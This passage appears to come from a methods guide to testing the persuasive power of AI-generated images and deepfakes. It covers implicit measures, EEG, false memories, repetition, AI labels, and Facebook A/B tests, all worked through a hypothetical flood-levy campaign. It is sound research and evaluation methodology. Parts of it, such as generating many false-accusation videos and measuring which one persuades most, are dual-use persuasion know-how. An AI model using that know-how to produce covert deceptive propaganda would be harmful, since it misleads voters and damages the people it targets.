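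### Adapting the method for a safety test

A safety evaluator could keep the panel, the feed and the placebo, but drop the brand scores. An AI-generated video falsely accusing the council of stealing money meant for flood defences could turn residents against the levy even if nobody remembers who posted it. Such a video would score low on an index that multiplies behaviour change by memory of the sponsor, even though its maker may want to stay anonymous.

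For the levy, the evaluator could generate forty videos from different prompts, show each to 150 people, and show a placebo to 6,000 others. If the videos' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for the average effect is about 0.6 points, small enough to detect an average effect of 2 points reliably. The standard error for any single video is about 2.1 points, so the evaluator should report the average and not name any video as the most dangerous without testing it again.

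Human-made videos about the same levy, tested at the same time, are a better benchmark for the result than the 0.8 points of a presidential ad, which would be misleading. The evaluator could also include a few old videos in every round of testing, to serve the same purpose as the norm in a commercial test. If an old video's effect falls from 2 points to 1, the audience or the political situation has probably changed, and a new generator that scores 2 points in that round has outperformed the old one.

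Half of the viewers could watch the video on its own, while the other half could come across it in a feed. The evaluator should decide beforehand which attitude question is the main result, to avoid the anti-drug campaign's problem of having many chances to find an effect. Participants who saw a false accusation also need to learn the truth before they leave, so any follow-up survey will measure the combined effect of the video and the correction.

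A commercial firm could recruit the panel and show the videos. The contract should require the firm to hand over each person's answers and the record of random assignment, because nobody can calculate a persuasive effect in points from an index alone.

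## Implicit attitudes, bodily responses and memory

Survey panels record only the answers people choose to give, and an image can change people in ways those answers don't reveal. Suppose the campaign for the flood levy generates a video in which looters break into flooded houses, and all the looters look foreign. Some viewers may like foreigners less afterwards but not say so, because they are ashamed of the feeling or have not noticed it.

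A randomised experiment can detect a change in attitude that viewers are unaware of, because it compares their attitudes with those of a control group. Asking viewers whether the video influenced them would miss this change, since they would say no. Self-reported attitudes still miss an effect when people hide their attitude, or when a question prompts them to think the matter over and give a considered opinion instead of their first reaction.

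Implicit measures try to get around this by inferring an attitude from the speed or pattern of people's responses in a task.

### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Say the levy's opponents generate a video that makes the leader of the council look dishonest. To test it with an IAT, a researcher shows participants photographs of the leader and of a rival politician, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words. Participants sort each item as fast as they can by pressing a left or a right key. *Executive Search Consultants' Biases Against Women (or Men?)* uses a common version with seven blocks, which would look like this for the council leader:

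| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | Leader | Rival | 20 |
| 2 (practice) | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | 20 |
| 3 (practice) | Leader, pleasant words | Rival, unpleasant words | 20 |
| 4 (test) | Leader, pleasant words | Rival, unpleasant words | 40 |
| 5 (practice) | Rival | Leader | 20 |
| 6 (practice) | Rival, pleasant words | Leader, unpleasant words | 20 |
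| 7 (test) | Rival, pleasant words | Leader, unpleasant words | 40 |

People who prefer the leader to the rival should find block 4 easier than block 7, because in block 4 the leader shares a key with the pleasant words. Half of the participants normally do the two pairings in the opposite order, so practice favours neither. Other versions differ in length. For example, the race IAT in *Implicit bias and experience influence overall but not relative trustworthiness judgment* has five blocks, and participants sort 120 faces and words in the first mixed block.

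The score, called D, is the difference between a person's mean response times in the two pairings, divided by the pooled standard deviation of that person's response times. If someone takes 850 milliseconds on average when the leader shares a key with unpleasant words and 750 when the leader shares one with pleasant words, and the standard deviation is 250, then

D = (850 − 750)/250 = 0.4.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes slow and fast people comparable. A person who takes twice as long over everything, with means of 1,700 and 1,500 and a standard deviation of 500, also scores 0.4. Before calculating the score, researchers discard responses too fast or too slow to be meaningful. *How to Set Focal Categories for Brief Implicit Association Test* discarded those under 300 milliseconds or over 10 seconds.

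D runs from −2 to 2, and zero means no preference. These limits hold if the standard deviation is calculated from all the responses to both pairings together. Someone who always takes exactly 850 milliseconds with one pairing and exactly 750 with the other would reach the limit. Every response would be 50 milliseconds from the overall mean of 800, so the standard deviation would be 50 and D would be 100/50, or 2.

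A single D score measures a preference, not a persuasive effect. The video's effect is its viewers' average D minus the average D of a control group. If viewers average 0.3 and the control group 0.4, the video has lowered the score by 0.1. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of individual scores makes it comparable with other results. If the standard deviation is 0.35, the effect is about 0.29 standard deviations, and a study would need roughly 190 people per group to detect it reliably.

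The IAT always compares two things, so this result could also mean that the video made people like the rival more. The affect misattribution procedure, which Keith Payne and colleagues introduced in 2005, avoids that problem. A photograph of the leader appears for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a symbol the participant can't read, typically a Chinese character. The participant tries to ignore the photograph and judges whether the symbol is more or less pleasant than average. If people call 45% of symbols pleasant after the leader's face and 55% after a plain grey square, their dislike of the leader has probably affected how they judged the symbols. But Hughes, Cummins and Hussey reported in 2023 that the effect comes largely from people who are aware that the photographs are influencing them, so the procedure may be less implicit than its inventors intended.

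### Deepfakes of a stranger

Hughes, Fried and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, used implicit measures to test how fabricated video and audio affect attitudes. Across seven preregistered experiments, 2,558 people watched or heard a stranger called Chris say either very positive or very negative things about himself. Some clips were genuine. In others, software had changed what Chris said by altering his face and mouth or cloning his voice.

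| Clip | Self-reported attitude | Implicit attitude | Intentions towards Chris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video (experiments 1a and 1b) | 2.60 | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| Deepfake video, reusing statements from another context (2) | 2.24 | 1.16 | not given |
| Deepfake video, with newly generated statements (4 and 6) | 2.35 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| Deepfake audio (3 and 5) | 3.21 | 1.41 | 3.06 |

*Difference between people who received the positive clip and people who received the negative one, in standard deviations.*

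Hughes and colleagues report using the IAT as the implicit measure in experiments 1a and 1b. They say experiment 2 followed a similar procedure, and they mention no other implicit measure for the remaining experiments.

These effects are far larger than those of political advertisements, which moved agreement by about 0.15 standard deviations in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues. One reason is that each figure compares two opposite messages, with no neutral control group. If the positive and negative clips were equally powerful, each accounts for half of the difference. The other reason is that participants knew nothing else about Chris, so they based their whole opinion of him on a minute of talk. The experiments did not include a text version of the same statements, which might have worked just as well.

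Comparing deepfakes with genuine clips is more informative, but many of the 22 studies reviewed in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* did not make this comparison. The deepfakes were 91% as effective as genuine clips in changing self-reported attitudes, 97% as effective on the implicit measure and 98% as effective on intentions. The implicit result is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 121%. The fakes used methods from 2019 and 2020 and mostly had visible or audible flaws, so current generators are unlikely to do worse.

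Knowing about deepfakes did not seem to protect participants. Among those who knew that deepfakes were possible and recognised the one they saw, the effect was still 1.98 standard deviations on self-reported attitudes and 1.35 on the implicit measure. However, many of those who recognised the fake may have been guessing. Participants' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes and the share of genuine clips they identified correctly, was 0.68. If both shares were 68%, then 68 of every 100 people shown a deepfake would have called it fake, and 32 of every 100 shown a genuine clip would have called that fake too. Perhaps 32 of the 68 who identified the deepfake would therefore have said the same about a genuine clip.

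Clark and Lewandowsky randomly assigned the warnings about the bribery video, so their experiment is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. Neither experiment shows that the damage lasts. In the two-country experiment that PsyPost described, viewers' negative feelings towards the deepfaked politicians had largely faded by the end of the week.

### Reliability and behaviour

Critics of the IAT object that people's scores are unstable. *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth* cites a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between a person's scores on two occasions was only 0.50, although answers within one sitting were fairly consistent (0.80). Some IATs are much less stable. In *Psychometric Properties of Two Implicit Associations Tests measuring Adult Attachment*, the correlations between sessions for individual blocks were 0.07 to 0.27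 in an IAT about avoiding closeness, compared with 0.59 to 0.72 in one about anxiety in relationships.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tell individuals how biased they are, a practice the blog Replication Index criticises. It matters less in an experiment, because errors in individual scores mostly cancel out in a group's average. For example, *Implicit and Explicit Measurement of Work-Related Age Attitudes and Age Stereotypes* reports an average D of 0.34 in favour of younger workers, and 0.35 when the same people were tested again a week later.

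If half of the variation in scores is noise, a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations appears as 0.28, and the researcher needs about 200 people per group instead of 100. Noise also means that we can't tell from the table of Chris's results whether the clips changed implicit attitudes less than stated ones, because a noisier measure would give smaller standardised effects even if the underlying change were the same.

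A more damaging objection is that IAT scores predict behaviour only weakly. The meta-analysis *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald et al., 2013) found an average correlation of roughly 0.15 between IAT scores and discriminatory behaviour or judgements, and found that the IAT predicted these no better than asking people about their attitudes. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 means that about 55% of people with above-average bias scores also show above-average discrimination, compared with 50% by chance.

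Kurdi and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, replied with a larger meta-analysis of 217 research reports and 36,071 participants. IAT scores and self-reports each predicted some behaviour that the other did not, with standardised weights of 0.14 and 0.11. Results varied widely, and the IAT predicted behaviour better in studies that closely matched the attitude to the behaviour. Both sides of the dispute found a weak average relationship, and they disagree mainly about whether good studies can find a stronger one. Both also looked at prejudice between groups, so the figures may differ for attitudes to politicians or policies.

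Implicit scores could predict behaviour well without influencing it. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher et al., 2019) covers 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures changed implicit scores, though often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They generally produced only trivial changes in behaviour, which the changes in scores did not explain. Most of the studies used a single short session, which may be too little to change behaviour, but persuasion tests usually consist of one short session too. A researcher who finds that a video lowers the leader's IAT score therefore has no good reason to expect fewer votes for the leader.

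### What an implicit measure adds

Self-reports clearly showed the effect for an unfamiliar person like Chris, so a researcher doesn't need an IAT to find it. The IAT is still useful as a check on honesty, because participants can guess that they are supposed to dislike a man who has just said terrible things about himself, and may say they do to be helpful. Faking a pattern of response times is harder, though not impossible. An implicit measure could also have helped test whether people who talked to an avatar chose the greener shampoo just to please the researchers.

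People have had years to form associations with a familiar politician or social group, and a 30-second video probably won't change those by anything like 1.4 standard deviations. A change of 0.2 seems more realistic and would take about 390 people per group to detect reliably. The extra cost may be worth it for a video like the one with the looters, where viewers have a motive to hide what they feel. For the levy itself, which nobody is embarrassed to support or oppose, it would be better to spend the money on a larger survey.

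### Eye tracking, facial coding and EEG

Advertisers have also tried to avoid self-reports by measuring bodily responses. Eye tracking uses a camera to record where people look, so it can show whether viewers of the flooded street noticed the campaign's logo. Facial coding uses software to classify expressions. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can follow a response within a fraction of a second.

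These methods are slow and expensive, so samples are usually tiny. Utah Valley University (2024) randomly assigned 244 people to watch or listen to a real or deepfaked speaker. Only 40 of them, ten per group, came to the laboratory for eye tracking and facial coding. The rest took part online.

The signals are also hard to interpret. An eye tracker records the same gaze whether someone staring at the council leader's face finds it trustworthy or suspicious. EEG is easier to interpret when an experiment changes only one thing. PsyPost's *Neurocognitive impact of deepfakes* describes a study in which people's brain responses to a smiling face were weaker when they believed it was a deepfake, but their responses to an angry face did not change. That is a reason to test threatening and friendly images separately, but a strong response to an angry face does not show that anyone's opinion has changed.

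Shitova, Kabalska and colleagues (2026), in *Minds Versus Codes*, used EEG and eye tracking to study how viewers respond to generated video. They made two advertisements for a fictional student careers service, with the same script, music and story. The video generator Hailuo produced one no later than September 2025, and student actors re-enacted its scenes for the other. Ten students watched each version and learned only afterwards whether AI had made it.

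Shitova and colleagues conclude that the AI advertisement matched and even outperformed the human one in evoking emotion. Their data support the first claim better than the second. Questionnaires showed no significant difference between the two versions in how viewers' moods changed. EEG software scored "engagement" and five other states from 0 to 100, and viewers' highest engagement scores averaged 81 for the AI version and 80 for the version with actors. The AI version produced higher average peaks of excitement (29 against 16), but also of stress (64 against 43). The stress might mean that the story gripped people, or that something in the video bothered them. Nearly half of those who watched the AI version had erratic eye movements, which could be a sign of confusion.

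With ten people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, and with six EEG scores there is a fair chance that at least one will differ by luck. Viewers who were moved did not always understand the advertisement. In both groups some people failed to connect the story with a careers service, and a few who watched the actors were so absorbed that they missed the logo.

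None of this shows which measurements predict what people later do. *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman et al., 2015) tested this by collecting six kinds of data on the same television advertisements and comparing them with each advertisement's effect on sales. The six were self-reports, implicit measures, eye tracking, heart rate and other bodily signals, EEG, and brain scans using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The fMRI scans added the most to what self-reports already predicted, and the best single predictor was activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward.

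This supports the use of brain scans, but not of bodily measures in general. Even then, a scanner is impractical for testing forty generated videos, and buying a product that looks rewarding is rather different from coming to believe that a council is corrupt. Eye tracking can still help explain a result. If a video fails to persuade, for instance, eye tracking can show whether viewers looked at the caption that made the argument.

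### False memories from edited images

An edited picture can also change what people remember about something they have already seen. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 200 Americans. Participants looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for another two. They then saw a second set, labelled as AI-enhanced, and answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether a bride had been smiling.

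The second set differed between the four groups of 50. The control group saw the original photographs again. Another group saw versions in which Photoshop's 2024 AI tools had altered 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle, removing melting ice or changing a runner's ethnicity. The last two groups saw five-second videos that the 2024 version of Luma's Dream Machine had made from the original or the edited photographs.

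| Second set | False memories | Correct memories | Confidence in false memories (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| Videos of original photographs | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

*Shares of answers about the 12 photographs chosen for editing. The remaining answers were "unsure".*

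People who saw videos of the edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as the control group (4.6 out of 12, compared with 2.3). Most of that increase came from the editing. Turning the edited photographs into video clearly reduced the number of correct memories, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not report a significant increase in false ones. Edits to people misled the most viewers (45% for video, compared with 19% in the control group). Edits to the surroundings, such as the weather or the time of day, raised false memories from 10% to 33%.

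The control group makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. Its members saw all the original photographs twice, while the other groups saw the originals of the edited photographs only once. The second viewing would have strengthened the control group's memory. A fifth group that saw the originals once and nothing afterwards would separate this benefit from the harm done by the edits. The memory test followed within minutes, and some participants may have remembered both versions but confused which they saw first.

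The label did not prevent the effect, although viewers learned from it only that AI had enhanced the images, not what had changed. Murphy and colleagues had also planted false memories with deepfakes, but no more consistently than with text. Their stories were about invented events, whereas an edited photograph alters something the viewer really saw.

A researcher could study this kind of effect in the town with the levy. Suppose residents saw photographs of last winter's flood at the time, and months later the campaign circulates a generated version in which the water reaches the windowsills. The researcher could randomly assign residents to see the generated version, the original or neither, and ask them a week later how high the water rose. The researcher would need to ask separately about support for the levy, because someone may misremember the water level by half a metre without changing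 their mind about paying for defences.

Memory also matters when someone corrects a fake. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), AI images that looked realistic and seemed to offer strong evidence for a headline predicted greater belief in false headlines. The experiment also tested memory for corrections, a sensible addition to any persuasion test involving false content because people can remember a striking picture long after forgetting that it was fake.

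### Repetition

Most experiments show each picture once, but people on social media may see the same one many times. Psychologists have known for decades that people judge repeated statements to be truer than new ones, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) describes this effect in people aged 5 to 80, and for material as varied as trivia, rumours, fake headlines and marketing claims.

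In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of repetition on credibility extends to pictures. Participants saw real photographs and AI-generated images. Later they saw some of them again, mixed with new ones, and judged whether each showed something real. They rated the repeated images as more credible, whether or not AI had made them, and the effect was similar across many kinds of image. The study first appeared in July 2025, so the images are no newer than that.

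The size of such an effect is the average rating of repeated images minus the average rating of new ones. If residents rate a generated image of the flooded street 4.4 out of 7 for realness when they have seen it before, and 4.0 when they have not, repetition has added 0.4 points. Researchers should randomly choose which images each person sees in the first round, because otherwise the repeated images might be the more realistic ones.

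American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* reports that the effect was stronger among sceptical participants, who generally gave images lower ratings. It suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. A simpler explanation is that people who already rate almost everything as real can't raise their ratings much.

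Repetition may help less when the exposures are far apart. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, varied the interval between the first and second showing of written statements for 608 people, and the effect of repetition shrank as the interval grew from minutes to a month. It is unknown whether the effect fades in the same way for pictures. For the flooded street, a researcher could randomly assign residents to see the picture once or five times over a fortnight, then measure whether they think it is real and whether they support the levy. Repetition could easily make residents more likely to believe the picture without changing their support for the levy. It would do the same for a genuine photograph, so repetition gives generated images an advantage only if their makers can circulate them more widely.

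## Separating the effect of content from the belief that it is AI-made

A resident who sees the generated picture of the flooded street may start to worry about floods, but may also suspect that AI made the picture and trust the campaign less for using it. If the first reaction adds 5 points to support for the levy and the second takes away 3, an ordinary experiment measures only the net effect of 2 points. That is enough for the campaign to decide whether to post the picture, but not to predict what will happen if a platform labels it or if next year's generator makes one that nobody suspects.

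### Crossing origin with a label

To separate the two reactions, researchers can show residents either a real photograph of the flooded street or a generated image of the same scene, and randomly add the label "AI-generated" to half of each. This is a 2 × 2 design, with four groups. Suppose support rises by these amounts compared with a placebo picture:

| | No label | "AI-generated" label |
|---|---|---|
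| Real photograph | 5 points | 3 points |
| Generated image | 4 points | 2 points |

The label lowers persuasion by 2 points whichever image it accompanies. Replacing the photograph with the generated image lowers it by 1 point. Without labels, some of that 1-point drop could come from viewers suspecting that AI made the generated image, because it may look more artificial. With labels, most viewers should think that AI made both images, so the difference is more likely to come from what the images show. The comparison works only if the images match closely, since deeper water in one of them could change people's minds however it was made.

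The label could also reduce persuasion by 2 points for the photograph and 4 for the generated image, perhaps because people who read the label look for flaws and find them only in the generated image. With a standard deviation of 25 points and no measure of attitudes beforehand, a study needs about 4,900 people in total to detect a 2-point effect of the label, and about 19,600 to detect an interaction in which the label's effects on the two images differ by 2 points.

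This design randomises the label rather than the belief. Suppose the label raises the share of viewers who think AI made the image from 40% to 80%, and lowers average support by 2 points. If the label works only by changing that belief, it lowers support by an average of 5 points among people whose belief it changed (2/0.4). But the label may also distract people or make the campaign look honest. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people real and generated faces with no label, "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". People looked at labelled faces in more but shorter glances. Including a "Made by a human" label helps separate the effect of a label's wording from the effect of having a label.

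After their experiment on the bribery video, Clark and Lewandowsky ran another with a 2 × 2 design. In September 2024, 223 people in the UK watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat, in either real footage of an actor or a generated version. Some first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake.

| | No warning | Deepfake warning |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Generated video | 87.5% | 56.0% |

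*Share of viewers who believed she had eaten meat and gave the video as a reason.*

Without a warning, the generated video was about as convincing as the real one. The warning lowered belief by about 31 points for the generated video but only 4 for the real one. Each group had only 50 to 60 people, so the difference between the two drops could be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points. Visible flaws may explain the larger drop for the generated video, since 24 of the 30 warned viewers who thought it was fake mentioned something about the video itself. If so, warnings will become less effective as generators improve and leave fewer flaws to notice.

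### Sorting viewers by what they believed

If a study skips the labels and instead asks everyone at the end whether AI made the image, comparing those who say yes with those who say no does not give the causal effect of the belief. People form the belief after seeing the image, and those who suspect AI may already have differed from the others.

Suppose half of the residents distrust the council and half trust it. The picture raises everyone's support for the levy by 4 points, whether or not they think AI made it, but distrustful residents are much more likely to suspect that it did.

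| | Support without the picture | Support with the picture | Share who suspect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust the council | 26 | 30 | 80% |
| Trust the council | 56 | 60 | 20% |

Viewers who suspect AI average 36 (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60), and the other viewers average 54. Suspicion therefore seems to lower support by 18 points, although it has no effect. Comparing each set of viewers with the control group is also misleading. The control group averages 41, so a researcher could easily conclude that the picture lowered support by 5 points among viewers who suspected AI and raised it by 13 among the rest.

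Adjusting for trust in the council would solve the problem here, because nothing else differs between the two halves. In a real study, researchers would have to measure every trait that affects both suspicion and support. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that this kind of bias can be any size and go in either direction. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals, 46.7% had adjusted for, or selected people by, something that the experiment could have changed.

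Whether people suspect that an image is AI-made depends on their prior attitudes. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 participants judged political images, half of them authentic, and said that 59% were AI-generated. They often mistook authentic photographs for AI-generated ones when the photographs conflicted with their partisan views.

Whether people suspect that an image is AI-made may also depend on how much they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a 2024 online test in which people judged whether humans or AI had made 50 pictures, and then named their favourite. The 9,152 participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. People may assume that a human made what they like, or they may like a picture more because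 they think a human made it. To find out which, researchers would have to change either how much people like a picture or who they think made it, and measure the effect on the other.

### A news photograph and its generated copy

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised comparison and one based on what participants believed. In the study, 2,870 UK adults read the same article from The Conversation about protests in California, with either an agency photograph or a closely matched image from OpenAI's DALL·E. Half of the images had a truthful caption, either the photographer's credit or a note that AI had generated the image. Participants chose whether to ask for the outlet's newsletter before saying whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

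| Image | Asked for the newsletter | Thought AI made the image |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, with credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, with label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Each person saw a randomly chosen image and caption, so differences between these rows estimate causal effects. Averaged over the captions, the AI image lowered demand for the newsletter by 0.8 points (95% confidence interval about −4 to 3). A large effect is unlikely, at least for this one picture.

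Demand for the newsletter was about 10 points lower among people who thought AI had made the image, even if they had seen the real photograph. That belief was not randomised, and people who distrust the media may be both quicker to suspect AI and less interested in a newsletter. The order of the questions also matters, because someone who has just turned down the newsletter may justify the decision by deciding that the picture was fake.

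Adena and colleagues also report that the AI image raised demand by about 10 points among people who misjudged the image's origin, and lowered it by about 10 points among those who judged correctly. They conclude that AI images increase engagement when nobody notices them. But their figures for the images without captions do not support this:

| | Thought it was real | Thought AI made it |
|---|---|---|
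| Photograph | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| AI image | 41.8% | 31.4% |

*Share who asked for the newsletter.*

Among people with the same belief about the image's origin, which image they saw made almost no difference. Those who misjudged the photograph thought AI had made it (31.3%), while those who misjudged the AI image thought it was real (41.8%). The AI image's apparent 10-point benefit among people who misjudged is therefore just the gap between the two beliefs, as is its 10-point penalty among people who judged correctly.

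The random captions could in principle be used to estimate the effect of believing that an image is AI-made. The credit made people about 4 points less likely to think AI had made the photograph, and the label made them about 6 points more likely to think it had made the AI image, a total swing of 10 points. The corresponding swing in demand was −2.7 points, which implies that the belief lowers demand by 27 points. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from a fall of 99 points to a rise of 44, because the captions changed few people's minds.

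### Deepfakes that viewers doubted

Even if suspicion makes people less interested in a newsletter, it may not protect them from a damaging video. In the two-country deepfake experiment mentioned earlier, viewers doubted the altered videos but still thought worse of the politicians, though the damage largely faded within a week. Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran the experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the US and the Netherlands, according to Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and in the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

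The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politicians. Seeing the video twice increased the damage among Americans without making the claims more believable. The Pelosi video did not make viewers more sympathetic to the riot.

The average drop does not prove that the videos affected people who saw through them. If a quarter of the viewers believed the deepfake and rated the politician 20 points lower, the average would fall by 5 points even if nobody else changed their mind. The researchers got better evidence by randomly assigning some viewers to read a fact-check after the video. The fact-checks made the deepfakes less believable but did not restore viewers' opinions of the politicians.

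*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on much larger groups than Clark and Lewandowsky did. In each of two experiments, 1,250 UK adults read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a generated witness accuse a politician of being the driver. People who first read a warning thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who saw no video. The warning said the video was probably a deepfake and its content was therefore likely to be false. A label that says only "AI-generated" would probably have less effect.

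*It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested false accusations that a genuine video of a political speech was misinformation or disinformation. The accusations made viewers find the video less credible but did not change their policy preferences. So a change in how credible people find a video need not change their other opinions much.

### Labels on text and on images

The captions in the newsletter experiment barely changed what people believed about the image's origin, so they were a weak test of whether that belief matters. Gallegos and colleagues ran a much stronger test with written arguments. Only 31% of participants who saw no label thought AI had written the text, compared with about 95% of those who saw the AI label. Yet the label changed the argument's effect on support by just 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

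In the final version, published in 2026, Gallegos and colleagues report that 92% of the people given an AI or human label believed it. Leaving out those who disbelieved their label increased the human label's advantage from 1.0 to 1.8 points, which was still not significant. The increase may be another case of bias from sorting people by belief. Disbelief was about twice as common with the human label, and if the disbelievers were mostly people the argument had failed to convince, removing them would make the human label look more persuasive.

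The result also seems to hold for chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that an AI label did not reduce persuasion, and ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion.

It is less clear that the result carries over to images, because a picture of a flood is evidence only if the flood happened, while a reason for supporting the levy is just as good or bad whoever wrote it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI images in social media posts, with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.14 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, or about 4 points on the levy scale. But in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, the AI label did not significantly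 change how accurate people thought the text was.

Labelling the images had little effect on people's stated willingness to share or like the posts. The experiments did not include real photographs or measure attitudes to a policy, so they don't show whether a label would make a generated image less persuasive. People might stop treating an image as evidence and still be frightened by it. To test this, a researcher could caption the generated street either "Our street last winter" or "What our street could look like", and randomise the AI label under each caption. If the label matters mainly because it undermines evidence, it should reduce the image's persuasiveness more under the first caption.

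### Disclose, conceal or randomise

Whether researchers should tell participants that AI made an image depends on the use they are testing. A propagandist would not label a fake, so researchers testing covert propaganda should leave the label off and tell participants the truth afterwards. Mentioning AI at the start would make participants more suspicious than people normally are when scrolling through a news feed.

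A campaign that discloses its use of AI needs a test that shows the label as people will see it. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds before the video, which is hard to miss. In the newsletter experiment, the label was a line under the picture, and only about half of the people who saw it said afterwards that the image was AI-generated. A test with a prominent warning could therefore underestimate how persuasive a campaign's pictures would be with an ordinary label. An advertiser would also need to know whether disclosure reduces clicks.

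Randomising the label makes sense for a developer that does not know how people will use its generator. In the invented results above, the generated image gains 4 points without a label and 2 with one. If platforms label 30% of copies, the average gain is 3.4 points (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2). This assumes that labelling some images does not change how people react to the rest. However, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media, cites research in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

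When researchers compare a generator with human-made material, they should normally hide or disclose the origin of both. Labelling only the generated images would make the generator look less capable than it is, although one-sided labelling may be the right comparison for a campaign that has to disclose AI but not human work.

Researchers should ask participants about the content's origin after measuring the main outcome. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, people who first rated how realistic and surprising the images were, and how well they supported the headlines, believed false headlines slightly less than people who had not (4.14 against 4.41 out of 10). Researchers can still use answers given at the end to check whether a label changed what people believed about the origin, as long as they compare the randomly assigned groups.

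To find out whether people who are generally sceptical of AI respond differently, researchers need to measure scepticism before participants see any images. Blackwell et al. point out that asking about it first can change how people respond to the experiment, while asking afterwards risks the bias described above. A separate survey at least a week earlier would reduce the problem, although they cite evidence that some effects of earlier questions can last for weeks.

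## Field experiments and real behaviour

Most participants in the experiments so far knew they were in a study and were paid to look. A field experiment is a randomised test in people's ordinary surroundings, with real behaviour as the outcome. The obvious place to run one with pictures is an advertising platform such as Facebook, Instagram or Google's network of websites. A platform can show two versions of an ad to thousands of people in a day and report each version's click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click. Often these comparisons are not randomised experiments, although their results look like those of one.

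### How a platform decides who sees an ad

Suppose the levy campaign wants to compare its generated picture of a flooded street with one of a flooded nursery. It gives Facebook both pictures, a target audience, a budget and an objective, such as clicks. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, which owns Facebook, then decides which ads to show. Each time Facebook could show an ad to someone in the audience, Meta holds an auction. The winner depends on what advertisers bid and on a prediction of how likely that person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

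In an A/B test, Meta randomly assigns each person to one of the two pictures. If the street picture wins an auction for someone assigned to the nursery picture, Meta withholds it and shows the next-best ad. Random assignment therefore determines which picture a person can see, but the auction still determines whether they see it, using predictions that differ between the pictures. This leads to "divergent delivery", in which two ads in the same test reach different mixes of people (Braun and Schwartz, 2024, *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*).

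Suppose people who live by the river click on anything about floods more often than people on the hill, and Facebook shows the street mostly to those by the river.

| Picture | Click rate by the river | Click rate on the hill | Share of viewers by the river | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 2.0% | 0.5% | 60% | 1.40% |
| Nursery | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20% | 0.92% |

The nursery does better with both river and hill residents, yet its overall click rate is a third lower. The campaign could correct for this if Facebook reported clicks separately for the two groups. But platforms report results only by broad categories such as age and gender, while their algorithms use far more information about each person.

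Braun and Schwartz saw this happen in 2018, when they tested 14 Facebook ads around Detroit, 12 of them recruiting for city jobs. Women made up 52.2% of the people shown the ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those shown the ads for patrol officers. If women clicked 1.2% of the time and men 0.8%, this gap of about five points would by itself change the click rate by only 0.02 points. But it shows that the algorithm was sorting people during the test, and researchers can't see how far it sorted them by other traits.

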